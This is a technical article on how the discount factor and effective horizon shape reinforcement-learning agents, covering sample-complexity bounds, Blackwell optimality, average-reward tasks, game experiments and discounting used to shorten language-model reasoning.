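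The rise shows that the extra weight on distant rewards was useful. Matthews and colleagues say the collapse is likely due to greater variance in the estimated returns, but they didn't test this. In OpenAI's Dota 2 experiment, by comparison, gains continued up to a mean horizon of 5,400 steps, though every agent was already skilled when the experimenters lengthened its horizon.

In these experiments, 2,000 steps may cover far more than 2,000 turns of the game, because three key presses can make the character rest for 99 turns.

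Matthews and colleagues also tested a hierarchical agent made of two policies. The controller sets the weight of each of five rewards: exploring, going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. These weights stay fixed for between 1 and 128 steps. The other policy chooses key presses to maximise the resulting mixture of rewards.

Matthews and colleagues varied the controller's γ while keeping the other policy's at 0.999, and found that it made little difference. Even with the controller's γ close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent outperformed PPO at 0.9995. They conclude that hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration, not by letting the agent reason further ahead. The agent's performance also generally improved as they gave it more rewards to mix, which supports that view.

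Their result doesn't show that the agent could do without a long horizon, because the other policy still maximised exploration with a mean horizon of 1,000 steps when the controller set it to explore. To test whether the agent needed that horizon, the experimenters would have had to lower both discount factors.

Some of the five rewards also reward the agent sooner for actions whose benefits come much later, as the rewards for gold and towers do in Dota 2. The entrance to one side branch of the dungeon is often on a level that the player has already passed. Plain PPO tended to keep going down and entered the branch in less than half of its games. With an added reward for going back up, it entered far more often, because it no longer had to learn the value of going back up from map rewards much later in the game.

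### What a higher γ costs

Raising γ increases the variance of the return. If the reward at each step has variance σ² and is independent of the others, the return has variance σ²/(1−γ²), which is about 50σ² for γ = 0.99 and 500σ² for γ = 0.999. An action that improves only the next few rewards changes the return by about the same amount in both cases, so the agent needs roughly ten times as many sampled returns to detect the improvement when γ is 0.999. If early luck affects all later rewards, as it often does in games, the variance can grow as fast as 1/(1−γ)², and the agent can need a hundred times as many.

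Theorists count the cost in samples, where a sample is one observation of what follows a given action in a given state. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning with a generative model*, showed that learning the best action values to within ε takes on the order of

1/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples for each state and action, apart from logarithmic factors, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. No algorithm can do better in the worst case. (Bounds for undiscounted average reward use a property of the environment in place of 1/(1−γ).)

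Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes 1/(1−γ) ten times as large, so for the same ε the agent needs 10³ = 1,000 times as many samples. But the maximum value is also ten times as large, so keeping ε fixed requires ten times the relative accuracy. An error of 1 is 1% of the maximum value at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

To hold the relative error fixed at η, set ε = η/(1−γ). The bound becomes

1/((1−γ)³ · η²/(1−γ)²) = 1/((1−γ)η²)

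and the same change in γ requires only 10 times as many samples.

Which of the two matters depends on the decision. For example, suppose an agent's error follows the bound exactly and is 1 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, the same amount of data gives an error of 31.6, because the error grows as 1/(1−γ) to the power 1.5. With ten times the data the error falls to 10, and with a thousand times the data it falls to 1. The table shows how large a single reward must be for its discounted contribution to exceed the error.

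| Distance of the reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999, same data | γ = 0.999, 10 times the data | γ = 0.999, 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.1 | 32 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 100 steps | 2.7 | 35 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 500 steps | 152 | 52 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 steps | 23,000 | 86 | 27 | 2.7 |

With the same data, the higher γ makes rewards more than about 380 steps away easier to detect and all nearer ones harder. Raising γ to reach a distant goal may therefore make an agent worse at the ordinary decisions it needs to survive until then. This could be one reason a long horizon ruined an agent's play in NetHack, although the bound describes a worst case and PPO's errors need not follow it.

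### Choosing a short horizon on purpose

If a high γ makes learning less accurate, an agent can do better by learning with a lower γ than the task's. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that builds a model of its environment from limited data and then finds the best policy for that model. The agent chooses its policy using a lower discount factor than the one used to judge it.

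Their explanation is that a low γ limits how many policies the agent can end up with. At γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, the same policy is best in every environment with the same states, actions and rewards, however the actions lead from state to state (if there are no ties). As γ rises, more policies become best in at least one of these environments, and none drops out. With 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies qualify once γ is high enough. When more policies are available, one is more likely to look best only because of accidents in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they call a restriction that reduces it a regulariser.

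Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much value the agent can lose. One part of the limit comes from using the wrong discount factor. It equals the largest reward, Rmax, times the difference between the two mean horizons:

Rmax · (1/(1−γ_task) − 1/(1−γ))

The other part comes from errors in the model. It grows as 1/(1−γ)² and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Raising γ reduces the first part but increases the second, so the total is usually lowest at an intermediate γ, which rises as data accumulates.

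The limit is too loose for choosing γ in practice. Suppose the task has 10 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. To keep the part due to model errors below 10 times Rmax with 95% confidence, an agent planning with γ = 0.99 would need about 27 million samples of every action in every state. With γ = 0.9, it would need only about 2,700, but the first part of the limit would then be 90 times Rmax, close to the maximum of 100 times Rmax that any policy can earn.

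Jiang and colleagues measured the size of the effect in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and two actions, judging every policy with γ = 0.99. The agents learned from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed at or below about 0.65, a mean horizon of less than three steps. Among fixed values, 0.99 did relatively badly when data was scarce, as did 0.3 when it was plentiful. Choosing γ by testing on held-out data did nearly as well as the best fixed value at every amount of data.

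They found the same pattern in a tree-search planner, which had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations per decision. The planner earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Amit, Meir and Ciosek extended the idea to algorithms that learn values without building a model. They showed that for several such algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping the original γ and adding an explicit penalty to the quantity the algorithm minimises. The learning target is the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, so lowering γ by 0.01 subtracts 1% of that estimate from the target, which pulls large estimates towards zero more strongly than small ones. In their experiments, how well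 the method worked depended on the amount of data and how evenly it covered the states.

A short horizon can also suit an agent that can't see everything relevant to its decision. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states and then made some of the states look identical to the agent. For each version, they found the lowest γ above which the best policy stopped changing. This γ tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all the states looked the same, γ = 0 was enough, because the agent could only pick the action with the highest average reward.

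They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five values of γ from 0 to 0.98. With accurate sensors, 0.98 worked best. With a little random noise in the sensors, some lower values could do better, and with a lot of noise the agents failed at every γ.

These results are good evidence for using a shorter horizon when an action's consequences soon fade and either data is scarce or sensors are poor. In Jiang and colleagues' random environments, each action leads at random to one of five states, so one choice makes little difference after a few steps. The pole-balancing agent earns a reward at every step and has to react within moments. Neither test contains a distant reward that an agent would miss by looking only a few steps ahead.

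Players can't see most of the map in NetHack, yet raising γ as far as 0.9995 improved PPO's results. One likely reason is that PPO learned from billions of steps rather than a few dozen short runs. In the robot-on-a-line example, however, no amount of data would help at γ = 0.9, because even an agent that exactly maximises its discounted return at that γ stays where it is.

### Small differences or uneven ones

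van Seijen and colleagues dispute a common explanation of why low discount factors fail. The explanation concerns the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. A lower γ makes this gap tiny in states far from any reward, so a small error can reverse the order of the two actions. If tiny gaps were the whole problem, larger gaps should help.

In their 50-state chain, multiplying the rewards by 100 hardly helped. Adding 100 to every action's value, which made the gaps between actions' values smaller relative to the values themselves, did little harm. They therefore blame differences in the size of these gaps across states.

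A simplified chain shows how large these differences can be. Suppose the only reward is 1, at the left end, and moves always succeed. From a state d steps away, moving left is worth γ^(d−1). Moving right wastes two steps and is worth γ^(d+1), so the gap is

γ^(d−1) · (1−γ²)

Moving from a state next to the reward to one 48 steps further away shrinks the gap by a factor of 1.6 when γ = 0.99, 157 when γ = 0.9, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ when γ = 0.5.

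In the chain experiment, the more neighbouring states shared a value estimate, the higher γ had to be for learning to succeed. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the usual training method, which minimises the average squared error, tends to produce errors of similar size everywhere. An error of 0.01 would be harmless near the reward, but far from the reward it would be much larger than the difference between the actions' values. They say this explanation needs further testing.

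If this explanation is right, the result with larger rewards is consistent with comparing a distant reward to the estimation error, because multiplying every reward by 100 can also multiply the errors by 100. Each gap then stays the same size relative to the error. On this view, a distant reward is hard to learn because it is small compared with the values the same network must represent elsewhere. The test that added 100 to every value is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because an amount shared by all states may be easy to learn.

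To test their explanation, van Seijen and colleagues had the program learn the logarithms of values. In the simplified chain, the logarithms of the two action values differ by the same amount, −2 ln γ, in every state. A small constant added before taking the logarithm keeps the result finite when the value is zero and determines how small a value the program can represent accurately. The method keeps separate estimates for positive and negative rewards because negative numbers have no logarithm. With these changes, the program that shared estimates learned the chain even at low γ.

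Van Seijen and colleagues then tried the method on Atari games, with a standard deep Q-network for comparison. In tuning on six games, the standard network did best with γ = 0.99, the highest value they tried, and the logarithmic version did best with 0.96. These values give mean horizons of 100 and 25 steps. Much lower values, such as 0.5, gave no overall improvement. The logarithmic version performed well in a larger test on 55 games, but the researchers suspect that other effects of the method contributed.

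A lower γ can also be better for reasons unrelated to estimation. In one of the paper's small tasks, an agent has 12 steps to collect a small reward and a large one. With a high γ, an agent that exactly maximises its discounted return goes for the large reward first and runs out of time before reaching the small one. With a low γ, it takes the nearer, smaller reward first and collects both. The high γ does worse because the discounted return does not include the 12-step limit.

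Che and colleagues avoid choosing a single γ by training four networks at once on the same experience, with mean horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes the outputs of its internal layers to the network with the next longer horizon. Each network learns only from its own errors, so the longer-horizon networks don't interfere with its training. Only the last network, with γ = 0.99, chooses actions, so the agent's goal stays the same.

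On 57 Atari games, this arrangement scored 1.06 on average at the end of training, compared with 0.93 for the standard agent, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. A single network enlarged to the same total size scored barely higher than the standard agent, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. When all four networks used γ = 0.99, the average fell by 0.06, nearly half of the improvement. The short horizons helped the agent learn, but a reward 500 steps away still had a weight of only 0.0066 in the last network.

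## A repeating task judged by its long-run average

Designers often judge an agent at a task with no natural end by its average reward per step over the long run. A one-time reward doesn't affect this average, and a reward a million steps away counts as much as a reward now. An agent that discounts can still earn the highest possible average if its γ is high enough. When the task has finitely many states and actions, some γ below 1 is always high enough, so a finite horizon is sufficient, though it can be many times longer than the cycle the agent repeats.

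### A circuit as long as the mean horizon

Suppose an agent can stay at home for a reward of 1 per step, or walk a circuit that takes 100 steps and ends back at home. The circuit's only reward is 150, on the last step. Staying averages 1 per step and the circuit averages 1.5. Over a million steps, repeating the circuit gives 500,000 more reward than staying.

Staying for ever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ). On the circuit, the first prize comes after a delay of 99 steps and another follows every 100 steps, so the return is

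150γ⁹⁹ + 150γ¹⁹⁹ + 150γ²⁹⁹ + … = 150γ⁹⁹/(1−γ¹⁰⁰)

At γ = 0.99, staying at home is worth 100 and repeating the circuit is worth 87.5. An agent that exactly maximises discounted reward therefore stays at home forever, even though the circuit takes 100 steps, the same as the agent's mean horizon.

This happens because, at the start of a lap, the prize is worth 150 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 55.5, while the 100 rewards the agent would get at home in the same time are worth 63.4, since nearly all of them come sooner. Repeating the lap doesn't change the comparison, because the agent faces the same choice after each one. An agent allowed only one lap would therefore switch to the circuit at the same γ as an agent that could walk it forever.

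The two options break even when

150γ⁹⁹ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹

which happens at γ ≈ 0.9923, a mean horizon of about 130 steps. Above that, the agent walks the circuit. The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the prize.

| Prize per lap | Average reward of the circuit | Break-even γ | Mean horizon at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.9874 | 79 steps |
| 150 | 1.5 | 0.9923 | 130 |
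| 110 | 1.1 | 0.9981 | 528 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 0.99980 | 4,984 |
| 100.1 | 1.001 | 0.999980 | about 49,500 |

The required horizon grows without limit as the circuit's advantage shrinks. On average, the prize comes 49.5 steps later than the rewards it replaces. When γ is close to 1, each step of delay reduces the prize's discounted value by a fraction of about 1−γ, so the whole delay reduces it by about 49.5(1−γ). If the circuit's average is better by a small fraction a, the agent needs a mean horizon of roughly 49.5/a steps to prefer the circuit.

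With a prize of exactly 100, the two options have the same average, but the exact maximiser stays at home for every γ below 1 because the rewards there come sooner.

### Why some γ below 1 is always enough

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ above some threshold below 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward isn't always Blackwell-optimal. For example, the circuit with a prize of 100 has the same average reward as staying, yet only staying is Blackwell-optimal.

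Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task's states, actions and rewards.) For any fixed policy, the value of a state is one polynomial in γ divided by another, as in the formula for the circuit. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. Only finitely many policies need comparing, because an optimal policy need only assign one action to each state. The values of different policies therefore cross at finitely many points below 1. Above the highest of these points the ranking of the policies doesn't change, so a policy that is best there remains best as γ rises to 1.

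Grand-Clément and Petrik define the "Blackwell discount factor" as the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. For the circuit with a prize of 150, it is the break-even value, 0.9923. They point out that it isn't enough for γ to be in the range where a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal, because another policy may tie with it there. In their example, three options are worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9. The option worth 1 is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards, but at exactly 0.75 the third option is also worth 1. A program solving the problem with γ = 0.75 could therefore return the wrong policy, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75.

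To use the threshold, a designer has to know roughly where it is. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that it is always below

1 − 1/(2N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N)

where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S·r·m^(2S)·4^S. Here S is the number of states, m is a common denominator for all the probabilities and rewards, and r/m is the largest reward. The proof treats both 1 and the highest crossing point as roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together.

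This limit is extremely cautious. The circuit has 100 states, whole-number rewards of at most 150 and no randomness, so m = 1. The formula then gives a mean horizon that is a number about 13,100 digits long, although 130 steps are enough. A planner whose calculation steps increase with the horizon could never use such a γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming could still solve the problem in polynomial time, because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ.

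The threshold's distance from 1 matters because standard methods solve a discounted problem in a number of iterations proportional to 1/(1−γ), as Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) explain in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*. There is a limit to how far better proofs can lower the proven bound on the threshold. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that some random problems with n states have a Blackwell threshold whose mean horizon is on the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a billion steps for 90 states.

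The requirement is milder for an agent that only has to maximise average reward in a problem without randomness. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result that a mean horizon of 8Wn³ steps is then enough, where W is the largest reward and all rewards are whole numbers. For the circuit, that is 1.2 billion steps, still far too many, but a number with 10 digits instead of 13,100. The whole-number condition keeps the limit finite. Expressing a prize of 100.1 in whole numbers means multiplying every reward by ten, which raises W to 1,001. A smaller advantage therefore requires a larger W, and the limit rises along with the horizon the agent needs.

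### What a good position is worth

The choices that need the longest horizons in the table make the least difference to average reward. When the prize is 101, an agent that stays at home loses only 0.01 per step. A designer who can accept a small loss of average reward can therefore use a shorter horizon. How short it can be depends on a quantity called the span of the bias function.

The bias of a state is how much more reward in total an agent starting there will collect than its long-run average would give, or how much less if the bias is negative. On the circuit with a prize of 150, each step forward brings every later prize one step closer, which is worth 1.5. An agent 99 steps into a lap is therefore 148.5 ahead of one just setting out, and on average it keeps this lead for ever. The span is the difference in bias between the best and worst states under a Blackwell-optimal policy, which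 is 148.5 here.

If the best achievable average is the same from every state, an exact maximiser's loss of average reward obeys a simple limit:

loss per step ≤ span × (1−γ)

If a policy's discounted return is computed from every step of a very long run, the average of those returns equals the average reward multiplied by the mean horizon, 1/(1−γ). This is because each reward counts with weight 1 in the return from its own step, γ in the return from the step before, γ² in the return from the step before that, and so on, and these weights add up to 1/(1−γ).

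From any state, the policy with the best average reward, ρ, has a discounted return of at least ρ/(1−γ) minus the span, since a poor starting position can lower the return by at most the span. The exact maximiser's discounted return is at least as high in every state, so its average reward is at least ρ − (1−γ) × span.

A mean horizon of span/ε steps therefore guarantees an average within ε of the best. In the circuit example, the span is 148.5 and staying loses 0.5 per step, so the exact maximiser must choose the circuit once its mean horizon exceeds 148.5/0.5 = 297 steps. The actual threshold is 130 steps, so this limit is too high by a factor of about two, rather than by thousands of digits.

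Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, use a similar result, which they credit to Wang, Wang and Yang (2022). They write H for the span, or any upper bound on it, and set γ = 1 − ε/H. The loss is then at most 8ε for a policy that maximises the discounted return exactly, and at most 11ε for one whose discounted return is within H of the best. The result applies when the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

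The tolerance for error is useful because a γ just above the threshold leaves almost no difference between the options. At γ = 0.9924, the circuit is worth 132.1 and staying 131.6, so an error of 0.3 in each estimate could reverse the choice. Denis (2019) warns in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that knows the right γ can end up with a policy that doesn't maximise average reward if its values are only approximately correct. Raising γ to 0.998 widens the gap in this example, making the circuit worth 678 and staying 500. A learning agent would have to weigh this wider gap against the less accurate estimates that a high γ usually brings.

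### How much data the average requires

Zurek and Chen used the link between average and discounted reward to work out how much data an agent needs. Their agent can try any action in any state in a simulator. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that it can find a policy within ε of the best average from a total number of samples on the order of

S·A·H/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in the worst case. Doubling the span doubles the amount of data, and halving ε quadruples it.

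Their algorithm solves a discounted problem with a mean horizon of 12H/ε steps, and its target is a discounted return within H of the best. The usual worst-case bound for discounted problems, 1/((1−γ)³ × error²) for each state and action, would give

(H/ε)³/H² = H/ε³

samples. Zurek and Chen show that when the span is no longer than the mean horizon, one factor of 1/(1−γ) can be replaced by H. The requirement falls to

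H·(H/ε)²/H² = H/ε²

For ε = 0.01, this is one hundredth as many samples. Fewer are enough because discounted returns vary less than the general bound allows for. Luck over a stretch of steps leaves the agent in a better or worse position, but the difference is worth at most H, however long the horizon is.

This algorithm needs an upper limit on the span, which a designer may not have and the agent can't reliably estimate from limited data. For any number of samples, Zurek and Chen construct two tasks that an agent can't reliably distinguish with that many samples, although one has a span of 1 and the other a span as large as they like.

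A later paper, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025), avoids the need for an estimate. Its algorithm takes n samples of every action in every state and tries each mean horizon that is a power of two between √n and n. For each horizon, it finds a good policy and calculates an average reward that the policy is very likely to reach. To do this, it multiplies the policy's lowest discounted return by 1−γ, as in the argument above, and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. It then keeps the policy for which the calculated average is highest. The algorithm needs no more data than the earlier algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors.

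### A mistake that can't be undone

An agent on the circuit that makes a poor choice can choose better as soon as it returns home. When a choice is irreversible, the span can be a very poor guide to the horizon the agent needs.

Zurek and Chen give an example with three states. In the starting state, the agent can move to a safe state that gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. Or it can take a reward of 1, with probability 1/T each time of moving to a third state where every reward is 0 and which it can never leave. The safe choice has the better long-run average, because an agent that keeps taking the risk will eventually end up in the third state. The span is 0 because an agent following the best policy receives exactly its long-run average from the first step, whichever state it starts in. A rule based on the span alone would therefore allow any horizon.

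The discounted value is 0.5/(1−γ) for safety and 1/(1 − γ(1−1/T)) for the risk. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, safety is worth 50 and the risk is worth 91, so the exact maximiser takes the risk. It chooses safety only when its mean horizon exceeds T + 1 steps, which is 1,001 here.

To cover such cases, Zurek and Chen add a second quantity, B, the longest average time that any policy can spend in states it will eventually leave for good. In this example, B is T. A mean horizon on the order of (B + H)/ε is then enough for every finite problem, and the number of samples grows as S·A·(B + H)/ε². An agent therefore has to look far enough ahead to see where a slow risk leads, even if its position has no extra value in the meantime.

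### Choices that change back as γ rises

Raising γ moves the agent from home to the circuit once, and it never moves back. Other choices can change more than once. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork where the left branch pays 10 immediately. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so its discounted return is

50γ − 50γ²

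This exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and it peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. Below this range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat an immediate 10, and above it, the loss one step later cancels most of the gain.

The same thing can happen over much longer delays. If the 50 came after 100 steps and the −50 after 200, the exact maximiser would take the right branch for mean horizons between about 78 and 310 steps. An agent with a horizon of 100 steps would therefore take it, but agents with horizons of 10 or 1,000 steps would not.

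Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 can therefore make the agent's choice worse, judged by undiscounted total reward. Average reward does not distinguish between the branches, because each gives reward only briefly and so adds nothing to the long-run average. Only the left branch is Blackwell-optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there can be any even number of such changes, at any values of γ. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other starts a chain of later rewards. The chain's discounted return is a polynomial in γ, so they can set the rewards to make it cross 1 at the chosen values. Testing an agent at a few values of γ therefore doesn't show what it would do at the values in between. A designer can be sure that the choice won't change again only above the Blackwell discount factor.

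In grid-world experiments with learning agents, Samiei and colleagues also found that a shorter horizon sometimes worked better than the longest one. When the agent had to collect 40 scattered rewards, mean horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best. When one valuable reward disappeared after a time limit and smaller ones remained, 128 steps worked best. These agents had to estimate their values, so the results don't show that an exact maximiser would also do better with a shorter horizon.

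### Tasks where no γ is high enough

Blackwell's theorem applies only when the number of states is finite. With infinitely many states, the agent's choice may never settle as γ approaches 1. Hutter's example is again the single reward that grows towards 1 until the agent claims it, and is worth (k−1)/k at step k.

An agent that expects to live for m steps, and doesn't discount, gets the most by waiting until step m. The longer its life, the later it claims. An agent that lives for ever and follows the limit of these policies waits at every step and gets nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked. Hutter remarks that letting γ approach 1 can produce equally poor results, and it does so here. Waiting one more step raises the discounted reward if

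γ·k/(k+1) > (k−1)/k

which simplifies to k² < 1/(1−γ). The exact maximiser therefore claims at about the square root of its mean horizon. That is step 10 for γ = 0.99, step 100 for γ = 0.9999 and step 1,000 for γ = 0.999999. Each of these agents collects at least 0.9, but the limit of their policies as γ approaches 1 is to wait for ever.

Since the reward depends on the step number, every step is a new state, and there is a different policy for every possible claim date. The values of these policies cross at infinitely many values of γ, which get closer and closer to 1, so there is no highest crossing point and no Blackwell-optimal policy. Judging the agent by its long-run average reward doesn't help, because claiming a single reward doesn't change that average.

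A fixed γ can also fail when a task's cycles keep getting longer. Hutter considers a reward stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on, whose long-run average is 1/2. As the runs lengthen, an agent with a fixed γ gives most of its weight to rewards in the current run, so it values the stream at nearly 1 per step at the start of a long run of 1s and nearly 0 at the start of a long run of 0s.

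Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 may leave this stream at any time for a steady 0.4 per step. When it reaches the start of a run of 100 zeros, the stream's discounted return equals that of a steady 0.27 per step. An agent that exactly maximises discounted return therefore leaves, if it hasn't already, and its long-run average reward is 0.4 per step instead of 0.5. A higher γ only postpones the mistake until the runs are longer. Hutter proves that the problem disappears if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, as it does when step k has a weight of 1/(k(k+1)). The agent's valuation of the stream then settles at 1/2.

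## Language models rewarded once, at the end of an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, it often gets a single reward, when the answer is finished, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Most of this training uses γ = 1, so the formula 1/(1−γ) gives an infinite horizon, even though nothing after the end of the answer counts.

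Some developers use γ below 1. At the first token, the reward can then be many times further away than the effective horizon, but it still determines what an exact maximiser writes because there is no earlier reward. With discounting, the maximiser chooses a longer answer over a shorter one only if the longer one is sufficiently more likely to succeed.

### Tokens, turns and the end of the episode

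In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the state for a large language model (LLM) as the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. Because episodes are finite, the return can't become infinite. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason developers commonly set γ to 1.

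A step can also be longer than a token, and we need to know its length to interpret γ, as with the frames of Dota 2. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of training environments for language models and compares three definitions of a step. If each token is a step, an episode can last thousands of steps. If each complete response is a step, a maths question takes one step, so γ has nothing to discount, while a game takes as many steps as it has turns. If the whole interaction is a single step, γ is in effect 1, and the model has no incentive to finish in fewer turns.

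### The price of a longer answer

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly and uses n tokens. If a correct answer is worth 1, the discounted return at the start is

pγⁿ

With γ = 0.999 and n = 10,000 tokens, an answer that is certain to be correct has a discounted value of only 0.000045. But discounting reduces the value of every answer of that length by the same factor, so an exact maximiser choosing among them still picks the one most likely to be correct.

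Length matters when answers differ in it. Adding m tokens is worthwhile only if they multiply the chance of success by more than 1/γᵐ.

| Extra tokens | Required increase, γ = 0.99 | Required increase, γ = 0.999 | Required increase, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 times | 1.11 times | 1.01 times |
| 1,000 | 23,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.11 times |
| 5,000 | 7 × 10²¹ times | 149 times | 1.65 times |

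The probability of success can't exceed 100%, which limits how many tokens the exact maximiser will add to an answer. With γ = 0.999, a model that succeeds 37% of the time can't gain from another 1,000 tokens, even if they would make success certain. A model that succeeds half the time will never add more than one half-life, about 693 tokens.

The exact maximiser compares the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference. At γ = 0.999, it will use 1,000 extra tokens to raise its chance of reward from 1% to 3%, but not from 50% to 100%. A fixed penalty of 0.0004 per token would reverse both choices, because the total penalty of 0.4 is more than the gain of 0.02 in the first case but less than the gain of 0.5 in the second.

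A per-token penalty also encourages the model to stop early on a question it cannot answer correctly, because a longer wrong answer scores lower. Discounting provides no such incentive, since a wrong answer has a discounted return of zero at any length.

### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and the extra tokens cost time and computing power. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten this reasoning. Their theory starts from an approximation for γ close to 1:

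return ≈ p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct answers. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest p and, among policies with that p, the lowest L. They assume a finite set of policies and a maximum answer length.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy answers correctly 60% of the time in 200 tokens, and another 80% of the time in 1,200 tokens. Exact maximisation favours the second policy only if the mean horizon is above about 3,500 tokens. If the second policy were correct only 61% of the time, the mean horizon would have to be above about 60,500 tokens.

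The approximation itself requires a long horizon. Ayoub and colleagues show that its error is at most

½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)²

where H is the maximum length. For H = 4,096, the longest limit in their main experiments, the error is at most 0.08 when γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999, the limit on the error is 8.4, which is useless for a return that can't exceed 1.

During training, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for correctness by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They didn't discount the tokens of the final answer or a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the entire response, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by about half a point to one point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised rapid changes to the model, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its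 ability to reason.

They trained each of four models with and without discounting. Discounted runs generate fewer tokens per answer, so where the difference mattered, they adjusted the number of answers to give both versions similar amounts of data. The table shows accuracy and average response length on the test questions.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discounted |
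|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
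| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, with little change in accuracy on most tests. The larger gains in accuracy are less certain than they look. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025, for example, amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 questions.

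Ayoub and colleagues chose γ separately for each model and training set, taking the value that gave the shortest responses among those that at least matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. The table therefore shows that a suitable γ existed in each case, not that discounting generally preserves accuracy. In a further test with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy, as expected from the penalty that discounting puts on length.

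### A number-guessing game

In one of the GEM environments, a model has to guess a number between 1 and 50, and after each wrong guess the environment tells it whether the number is higher or lower. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on this game with each turn as one step, and smaller values of γ led to games with fewer turns. The model moved towards binary search, in which each guess is the middle of the remaining range. They put the optimal number of turns at log₂ 50, or about 5.6, but an exact count for binary search gives an average of 4.86 guesses and a maximum of six.

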